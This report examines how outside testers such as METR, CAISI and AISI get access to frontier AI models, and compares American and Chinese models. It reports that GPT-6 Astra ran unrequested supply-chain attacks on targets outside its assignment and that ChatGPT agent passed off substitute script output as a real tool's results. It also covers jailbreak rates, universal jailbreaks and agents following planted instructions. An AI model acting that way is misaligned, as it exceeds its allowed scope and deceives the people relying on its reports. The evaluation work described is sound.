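The evidence from the cyber range is less clear. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 in the first part of the attack, then stopped making progress. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. For Kimi K3, the joint assessment gives results only up to 100 million tokens, so a larger budget might have raised its score. METR's check for models that ran out of tokens reduces this problem but requires more staff time.

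HAL found that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Choosing the lowest setting to save money can also cost more. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with its reasoning setting at "none", and 62.7% for $26,098 at the maximum.

The scaffold also affected the cost of testing Astra. With features that OpenAI designed for managing long conversations, the model scored 99.9% for $18,817. At the same reasoning setting in ARC Prize's standard set-up, it scored 54.8% for $40,705. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies because it is the same for all of them, but it cost more here, and a strict spending cap would have affected it more.

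### What testers choose to test first

METR warns that it may skip some releases. To assess the risks of autonomous AI, it prioritises frontier models, especially those for which it is already preparing a risk report with the developer. The time horizon of a model behind the frontier is less likely to change anyone's judgement about those risks, so testing it can remain the lowest priority even if the test would be cheap.

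AISI used a different rule for its July comparison. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was possibly the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out. This is sensible if the aim is to learn when attackers can first download a model with a given ability. But AISI has to judge which models might lead before testing them, and the rule leaves out any developer whose model seems likely to come second.

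Political decisions can matter more to a government tester than the cost or difficulty of a test. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. If this one person's account is correct, neither money nor staff time explains the delay. CAISI and AISI later published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, so quick publication is possible when officials want it.

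In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese models' ability to spread propaganda. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and his complaint is about what CAISI publishes, so it does not establish that the testing stopped. But a tester can include a developer in one series of tests and drop it from another, and readers may not know whether the tester lacked staff or changed its policy.

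### Who pays, and whether free credits affect coverage

Developers can reduce a tester's costs by letting it use their models for free. If this strongly affected which models were tested, the companies that gave the most free access would have the most published results, and those that gave none would have few or none.

METR's record only partly fits this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most results, gave it free tokens, but so did Meta, Amazon and xAI, which have no score on its current suite. METR also tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement. So free tokens don't guarantee a published score, and METR can publish one without them, at least when a model is cheap or open-weight. They may matter more for expensive closed models, where 1,000 long runs could cost many thousands of dollars.

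HAL's funders included Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and OpenAI gave it API credits to evaluate OpenAI's models. Of the nine main models HAL tested, four came from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic and DeepSeek, and one from Google. OpenAI's larger share might reflect the credits, but it might also reflect how many models OpenAI releases and how widely people use them. The HAL paper mentions no credits from DeepSeek, which had one more model in the study than Google.

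The missing Opus 4.1 result is the clearest evidence that free credits affect which models are tested. Kapoor and colleagues said they skipped the test because it would have cost $20,000, and they acknowledged credits only from OpenAI. With similar help from Anthropic, they could probably have run it. Credits could have changed coverage here just by making the test affordable, without influencing anyone's judgement.

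ARC Prize takes donations and computing credits from AI companies, and lists xAI and Google among its supporters. It discloses this help and says the support has no influence on what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. It also says staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about that company's models. An academic panel reviews the general policy, but not every result. These protections are useful, but outsiders cannot check whether ARC Prize would have spent $358,500 on Astra without help from OpenAI, because the post does not break down who paid.

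Developers can also pay for the test itself. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and later commissioned harder problems. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role, and that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. OpenAI's funding helped determine which abilities had a good test, though Epoch AI still tested other companies' models. A developer has less reason to pay for a test that might show its models to be dangerous.

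## How do access rules and release dates decide which models are tested?

A tester with enough money and staff still needs access to the model. Testers can get it in four ways, and each works better for some developers than for others.

| Route | What the tester needs | Developers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | The developer's consent, and controls on who can use the model | Large American companies that already work with testers |
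| Public API | An account, and acceptance of the developer's filters and data rules | Companies that sell their best models openly |
| Outside host | A company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data | Open-weight developers popular enough for hosts to offer their models |
| Downloaded weights | Chips and engineers | Open-weight developers, especially those with smaller models |

Testers can get a model before release only through an agreement with its developer, which is also the usual way to get a closed model without its filters. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. But the developer can end the arrangement, and the Associated Press pointed out that the big AI companies can limit independent evaluation firms' access.

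Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer stop anyone from testing that model. The hardest models to test are therefore closed ones whose developers have no agreement with testers. Outsiders can test these models only as sold, after release and with the filters on, and only if the product has an API.

### Agreements with the two governments

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign testing agreements with the US government. CAISI announced the agreements in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings. All five companies are American, if Google DeepMind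 is counted as part of Google. Neither round included Meta, Amazon or Nvidia.

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

AISI's arrangements are also voluntary. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI alongside its American one. On its website, AISI advertises "priority access to top models" and a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, though such a memorandum does not necessarily guarantee access to any particular model.

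### Are companies that sign tested more often?

Signing an agreement makes little difference to whether a developer appears in published test results. Only two of CAISI's five partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, have named scores in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. The assessment also includes Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models CAISI could test without agreements because their weights are public. Microsoft has agreements with both governments but no named result from METR or CAISI.

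Signatories are probably tested more often in private. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations include unreleased models, which it almost certainly needed their developers' consent to test. But CAISI has not said how many evaluations each company received. The three newer partners had signed up only about two months before the GLM-5.2 assessment came out. OpenAI and Anthropic make many of the most capable models, so CAISI might have used those models for comparison even without agreements.

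Later reports could have shown whether the new agreements made a difference. But in June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. CAISI still published at least two reports in July, both about Chinese models, but the Associated Press reported that by November it had stopped publishing them. The government may now be testing Google's and xAI's models much more than before without publishing the results.

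### When a government withdraws permission

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given it Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations had the model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

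On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

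That last claim is hard to reconcile with De Zoete's statement that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless the American reviews usually finished early. News reports also differ on Mythos 5.1. Mint treated its absence as a sign that Anthropic was following the request, while Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model.

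The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, which the Telegraph had reported on 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He would not promise that this would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

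METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so a seventeen-day gap just before a launch could use up all the time a tester would have had with the unreleased model.

The episode also shows how closely one tester's access can depend on another country's government. The office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asked companies to hold models back from the British tester. Cairncross had been invited to help manage CAISI, the American tester, about six months before that request, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information.

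AISI still has to ask AI companies for access to their models. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking AI companies for transparency and offering them independent evaluation by AISI.

### Keeping the questions secret

When a tester uses an API, it sends the whole task to another company's servers. If that company stores the task and trains its next model on it, the model may do well because it has seen the problem before, and the tester may have no way of knowing. A tester that suspects a leak has to replace the task for every developer, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

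This is why METR insists on hosts that keep no data. An open-weight model that few companies offer may have no suitable host, in which case METR would have to rent chips and run the model itself.

With a closed model, the tester has to rely on the developer or its cloud partners to keep the data private. The tester can probably get a credible promise more easily from a company it already works with.

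In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran American and Chinese models differently. It used cloud services for the American models. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers instead of using the companies' APIs or an outside host. CAISI does not give a reason in its notes on the set-up, but one effect was that Z.ai and DeepSeek never received the questions in PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

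When testers run a model themselves, their copy may not behave like the developer's. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its own users. As with DeepSeek V4, CAISI reproduced some of the developer's own scores, this time partly to check that compression had not damaged the model.

CAISI warned that tests through the companies' APIs might give different results, especially on safeguards and security, because a company can add filters to its own service that are absent from the downloaded weights. CAISI's safeguard results therefore apply to an attacker using a downloaded copy, and misusing the model through Z.ai's own service might be harder.

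Testers can download a model only if its weights are open. If a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, CAISI can test it with private questions only by sending them to servers that CAISI does not control. However, CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public, so they have not relied only on downloading public weights to test Chinese models.

### Terms, nationality and filters

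Legal terms can limit where a tester runs a model and what the tester may publish. Examples are Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 and METR's non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some restrictions depend on the user's nationality. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A developer has to check its users' identities to follow a rule like this, which could also create problems for an American tester with foreign staff. Mythos 5.1 was restricted by location instead. AISI said in its September letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to it.

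Safety filters can make a score misleading even when the tester has full access to the public model. Suppose a model would score s without filters, and the filters block a share r of its attempts regardless of task difficulty. If blocked attempts score zero, the tester will measure s × (1 − r).

On the browser-attack test ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% in CAISI's tests with its filters off, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If the filters had been on and blocked 47% of GPT-5.5's attempts, the two models would have scored about the same, and OpenAI's better protection would have looked like a lack of ability.

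CAISI separately tested the deployed versions on ten ExploitBench tasks, counting how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or its filters blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Comparing models through public services would therefore tend to make those with weaker safeguards look relatively more capable.

An agreement does not remove this problem completely. CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place, even in its capability tests, so a model that often refuses may still be more capable than its score suggests.

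### Three limited releases

Developers have begun giving a small group access to their strongest models before selling them widely. During that period, a tester outside the group cannot buy access. The timeline below covers Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

METR's log gives the publication date for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) covers the evaluation. The Astra dates come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from ARC Prize, and from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) describes Google's launch.

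| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | METR evaluates an early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 8 May | METR publishes its time horizon for Mythos Preview |
| July | CAISI publishes cyber and other scores for Mythos Preview |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins giving Astra to selected organisations and says that paying ChatGPT users and API customers will get it within days |
| 3 September | ARC Prize publishes Astra's scores on its puzzles |
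| 28 September | AISI publishes results from its pre-release tests of Astra |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first |
| 12 October | Narayan says that AISI is testing Argon, but gives no results |

An outside score for Astra on abstract puzzles was available the day the model was released. AISI had tested Astra before release, but its findings on what the model might do in a cyberattack came out 25 days later. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out an unrequested software supply chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

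AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so a researcher with an ordinary account would have struggled to repeat the tests.

METR published its estimate for Mythos Preview more than five weeks after evaluating the model. It labels the entry "early", which suggests another drawback of testing before release. If the developer improves the model after the test, the published score will be too low for the version customers use.

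### Models that never come out

If a developer shelves a model or uses it only internally, METR or CAISI may have tested it without publishing a result. The developer's newest public score is then for an older, possibly much weaker model.

How much a missing score matters depends on the risk. Criminals cannot use a model that its developer keeps to itself unless someone steals it, so its missing score has little bearing on what attackers can do today. The gap matters more for the risk Burnham described of AI systems improving themselves with little or no human involvement, because this could happen inside a company with a model it never sells. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, might be able to see such models.

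If developers hold back the models that worry them most, published results will come disproportionately from models they thought safe enough to release. Even testing every public model would then underestimate the most dangerous abilities that exist.

### How delay makes a developer look behind

METR's publication dates and the release months in CAISI's assessment show how long after release METR added each model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR had added it by the 20th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added it on 4 February, between five and nine weeks later. METR added Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B about nine months after its release.

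Suppose the longest time horizon of any model doubles every D months. If a tester publishes a result m months after a model's release, that horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(m/D). If D is four months and the delay is nine, the factor is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. A model that matched the best on its release day would then appear with a time horizon about a fifth of the current leader's. Readers who looked only at the latest results would think its developer was nine months behind.

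Comparing models by release date corrects this error. CAISI did this when it matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The six-month gap between the two models doesn't depend on how long CAISI took to write its report.

Release dates don't help readers until the result is published, though. Until then, readers can judge the developer only by its previous model, which they may be comparing with a competitor's new one. Testers with an agreement can start weeks before launch, while those without one have to wait for release day and then need at least a week or two to do the work. So a developer that gives nobody early access will tend to look further behind than it is, even if testers treat its models like everyone else's once they have them.

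## Can outside testers run premium tiers and agent products?

Testers can run a premium tier, a more expensive version of a model that uses more computation on each answer, if its developer sells it through an API. If the developer offers it only in a chat app, testers have to enter every question by hand. They often have the same problem with agent products, applications in which a model uses tools such as a browser over many steps.

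METR's log includes no premium tiers or agent products, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 mentions none. METR has tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but despite the "Pro" in its name, that is a standard model, not a premium tier like OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

### More computation per answer

A premium tier may use the same model as the standard version. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as GPT-5.5 run with more parallel computation. In Grok 4 Heavy, several agents work on a task independently and then evaluate each other's answers, according to xAI's description in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*.

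Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. A single attempt will probably fail. But in 20 attempts the right answer will usually be the most common one, so a system that picks the most common answer will usually succeed. If the model instead makes the same mistake 60% of the time, this method will usually pick the mistake.

Extra attempts can be expensive. ARC Prize listed a retail cost of $2,680 for OpenAI's o3 to make six attempts at each of 100 puzzles. A version that used 172 times as much computing power made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and scored about 12 percentage points higher. At the same price for computing power, it would have cost about $461,000.

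The benefit also has limits. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the FrontierMath benchmark 32 times and concluded that another 100 attempts would not uncover many more problems the model could solve.

### Testing through a chat window

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had no API when Epoch AI tested it in 2025, so four people entered 350 FrontierMath problems into the Gemini app over several days. For each problem, they copied the response, saved the answer as a separate file and took a screenshot to show that Deep Think mode was on. A second person checked the screenshots.

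Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Deep Think gave no response to nine problems even after ten tries. Epoch AI accepted other answers that were correct but in the wrong format. This added eight correct answers on the benchmark's three easier tiers, where Deep Think scored 29%. Strict automatic marking would have given it about 26%.

Each of those problems took only one message, while each of METR's roughly 1,000 runs takes many steps inside METR's own test environment. To test a chat-only product, someone would have to copy commands and results between the chat and that environment by hand. METR could run a few tasks this way, but hardly its whole suite.

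Testers also have little control over a chat app's tools. The web version of Grok 4 Heavy searched the internet so readily that it often found published solutions to problems Epoch AI wanted it to work out itself. Deep-research products, which search many sources and write a report, pose the same problem for testers. OpenAI can turn browsing off to measure a model's own hacking skill, but a tester using the finished product may not be able to.

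Automating the chat window could break the developer's rules. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI's policies forbid users from getting around its usage limits. Testers who ask dangerous questions also risk being banned. When OpenAI took two days of conversations from testers it had recruited and put them through its normal enforcement process, staff banned every tester who had been active. An outsider who ran a biology test without OpenAI's permission could expect to be banned too.

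### Which products outsiders have tested

The table covers the main premium tiers and ChatGPT agent.

| Product | Access | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro | API | Epoch AI's general index |
| GPT-5 Pro | Chat app, then API from October 2025 | Epoch AI's general index and FrontierMath |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | API within about a day of launch | Epoch AI's general index, Artificial Analysis |
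| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini app | Epoch AI's FrontierMath |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Probably arranged with Google | ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Website | Epoch AI's FrontierMath, hardest tier |
| ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT, or by arrangement with OpenAI | SecureBio's biology tests, published by OpenAI |

GPT-5 Pro is the best check on whether testing by hand gives a fair score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved six of 48 very hard problems through the web app, one more than Deep Think. When OpenAI released an API for it, Epoch AI repeated the test with its usual scaffold and GPT-5 Pro again solved six, so the web app did not distort the total on this test. GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems across the two runs, which suggests that its one-problem lead over Deep Think means very little.

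Google commissioned the Deep Think study, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Google had reason to pay for it because the work was slow and a good independent score is useful publicity. Developers have less reason to pay testers to enter questions about weapons by hand for days.

ARC Prize tested the later Gemini 3 Deep Think on private puzzles. Google (2026) cites the verified result in its evaluation notes, but reports its own score for the model on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. ARC Prize notes on its leaderboard that one unreleased model's costs are provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices. If that model is Deep Think, as seems likely, ARC Prize had access before Google had set a public price. Independent testers can therefore evaluate a premium tier without an API on general sale, if the developer wants them to.

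Outsiders did not need such help with GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI updated its safety documentation to cover the API on 24 April 2026, the day after launch, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5 Pro* gives the model's price, speed and running costs. Testers who leave it out are more likely to lack money or time than access. A premium tier that makes ten attempts at every step would raise a tester's token costs about tenfold.

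### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It could research a question across many websites, operate a browser, run code in a terminal and read a user's connected files. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but applied the label as a precaution because several small improvements had brought its models close to the threshold.

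Eight people from SecureBio tested what OpenAI's agent could do. OpenAI gave them a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests, but they still had to use it through ChatGPT. They chose 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 usually got wrong and 10 that it could answer. The agent did no better than o3. OpenAI could test on a much larger scale than SecureBio, and ran 350 of SecureBio's virology questions itself.

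The agent also changed partway through SecureBio's work. It stopped searching and running code at length and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on two other sets of questions, about dangerous pathogens and molecular biology. SecureBio had tried only ten questions from each set, and the results are weak evidence of how the agent performed before the change.

The agent did better on ten hard biology questions that depended on finding obscure publications, answering four correctly compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. With so few questions, an agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each, would still answer four or more correctly about one time in 20. But two SecureBio virologists who spent about ten hours questioning the agent also found it better than earlier models at locating obscure sources.

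In another test, the agent could not install a biological design tool. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. OpenAI limited what the product's terminal could download, which may explain the failed installation. A tester with API access could have installed the tool in advance and learned whether the model could use it.

The two government testers, CAISI and AISI, tested safeguards rather than capability. OpenAI gave them early access to prototypes, along with specific biology questions to try. AISI also saw OpenAI's private policy text and the reasoning of the monitoring model that checks answers. Over four rounds, this work uncovered seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI says it fixed them all. According to OpenAI's account of the collaboration, its staff met with AISI about once a week during the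 testing. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the safeguards and found three partial weaknesses.

ChatGPT agent therefore got more outside attention than most models do. But OpenAI arranged the access and published the findings, and none of this work produced a score that readers could compare with scores for Google's or Anthropic's products. Even on FrontierMath, OpenAI ran the agent and Epoch AI only graded the answers.

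### How much progress the missing tiers represent

Epoch AI's general index gives a rough idea of what testers miss when they run only the standard model. In Epoch AI's 2026 table of model scores, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and GPT-5.5 has 158.6. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the difference is worth:

2.7 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 2.2 months of progress

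A later edition of the index, with data from 1 September 2026, allows the same comparison for five pairs of models. In that edition, Epoch AI estimates the pace at 14 points a year since September 2024. The last column shows the time from the Pro model's release date, as listed in the index, until a standard model from any developer beat its score.

| Standard model | Its score | Pro version's score | Gap in months of progress | Days until a standard model scored higher |
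|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.4 | 58 (GPT-5) |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.2 | 42 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.5 | 56 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 1.8 | 49 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 2.6 | 47 (Claude Fable 5) |

A tester that ignored every Pro model would thus have seen a standard model with a higher general score within about two months of each Pro release, by the index's dates. The actual wait after GPT-5 Pro was longer, because the index seems to date it from its API release, when ChatGPT subscribers already had it.

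The individual gaps are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, as do those for the other pairs with published intervals. But the Pro version scored higher in all five pairs, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the extra computation made no difference and each result were a coin toss. The gap has also grown since GPT-5, so the two-month estimate may soon be too low.

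No such estimate is possible for Deep Think, Grok Heavy or ChatGPT agent, because none has a score in this edition of the index. Epoch AI gives a model a general score only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and typing that many into a chat app would take a lot of work.

### Why dangerous capabilities may differ

The two-month figure is an average over many kinds of task, and the benefit of a premium tier varies between them. In OpenAI's own results table, GPT-5.4 Pro led GPT-5.4 by almost 11 percentage points on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (38.0% to 27.1%). GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5.5 by only about four points (39.6% to 35.4%), even though the gap on the general index had widened. The table also lists a score of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, but none for either Pro model.

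Parallel attempts should help most when the system can check which one worked. Hacking often allows this, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. A premium tier could therefore be considerably better at hacking than you would expect from its general score. But an attacker can also run the standard model many times, and AISI's usual ten attempts at a cyber range already capture some of the benefit of repetition.

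In biology, the model usually cannot check whether a laboratory procedure works. Comparing several answers may remove careless errors, but it will not correct a mistake that appears in all of them. I therefore expect a Pro model to help less in biology, although no published outside test compares one with its standard version on dangerous biology.

An agent product's tools can matter more than its extra computation. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* concluded that the product performed much like o3 on OpenAI's evaluations. SecureBio agreed about tasks that did not need searching, but found that combining many sources gave the agent some new abilities that would be especially useful to a malicious user. A general index made up mostly of questions that don't require searching could miss that change entirely.

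OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately when it thinks Pro's extra computation could materially change the risk. This is a reasonable way to save effort if OpenAI correctly predicts where the two versions will differ. METR and CAISI have published no results that name Pro models and would let outsiders check those predictions.

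## What have the US and UK governments learned by testing Chinese open-weight models?

The best Chinese open-weight models come close to the best American models in mathematics and science but are well behind in hacking and large programming jobs. CAISI found this pattern in both 2025 and 2026. AISI's named results cover only hacking, where it put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026. The table lists the evaluations that the two governments published between September 2025 and July 2026.

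| Published | Tester | Models | Access | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Sept 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Downloaded weights | 19 benchmarks |
| 12 Dec 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Public weights | 8 capability benchmarks, plus censorship |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own copy on cloud servers | 9 capability benchmarks |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's own copy on cloud servers | 9 capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards |
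| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hosts other than the developers | 70 short cyber tasks, plus cyber ranges |
| 23 July 2026 | CAISI and AISI | Kimi K3 | Before the weights were public | One cyber benchmark and one cyber range |

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, told CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Two months later, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used public benchmarks and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of through the developers' APIs. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because the other models' weights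 are not public.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more.

The differences in security were even larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task. According to MeriTalk, CAISI called the results preliminary and acknowledged that its methods had limitations.

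Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it the same month. CAISI found it was the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks that required it to act over many steps. These are five of the eight benchmarks, with scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
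|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

CAISI described Kimi as only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, which doesn't fit the cyber scores well. Kimi gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench, its largest gain on any of the eight benchmarks, but none on Cybench. Someone who had seen only one of these tests would have misjudged how much Chinese models had improved at hacking.

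CAISI also found that Kimi's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such test, which supports Ro Khanna's complaint that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda.

### Why DeepSeek V4 looked stronger in DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek's own tests made V4 Pro look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did. The difference came largely from three tests that DeepSeek's technical report did not include, shown in the last three rows of this table. Scores are again in per cent.

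| Benchmark | Private questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | No | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | No | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | No | 32 (estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench | Yes | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |

GPT-5.5 led V4 by 7 points on one programming test, SWE-Bench Verified, and by 34 on another, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. One possible explanation is that V4's training data included some of the public SWE-Bench problems but could not have included PortBench's.

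GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's small and cheap model, scored almost the same as V4 on both tests, so its score fell about as steeply from one to the other. A simpler explanation may be that PortBench is harder, and better at separating models that look alike on an older test. Leaked questions could still have helped V4, or both models, but the gap between the two benchmarks isn't good evidence that they did.

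V4, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored 800 (± 28) on CAISI's overall scale, and OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 749 (± 46). The margins overlap, so CAISI could not clearly rank one above the other.

DeepSeek did better on cost than it had the year before. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. In May 2026, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that were significantly weaker on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, and a different selection rule could have changed the result.

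### GLM-5.2, tested separately by both governments

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and claimed that its coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI disagreed in an assessment it finished about three weeks later. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Even the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's May report. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, by 75.3% to 87.1%, so the evidence against Z.ai's claim does not depend on a private test.

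CAISI nevertheless concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was not ahead of DeepSeek V4 on PortBench, where V4 scored 43.8% and the difference between the two was well within the margin of error.

Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber benchmarks, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's report added to what the public knew about the model as well as checking the developer's claims. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, against 48.4% for Opus 4.8, 65.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. Across its cyber tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

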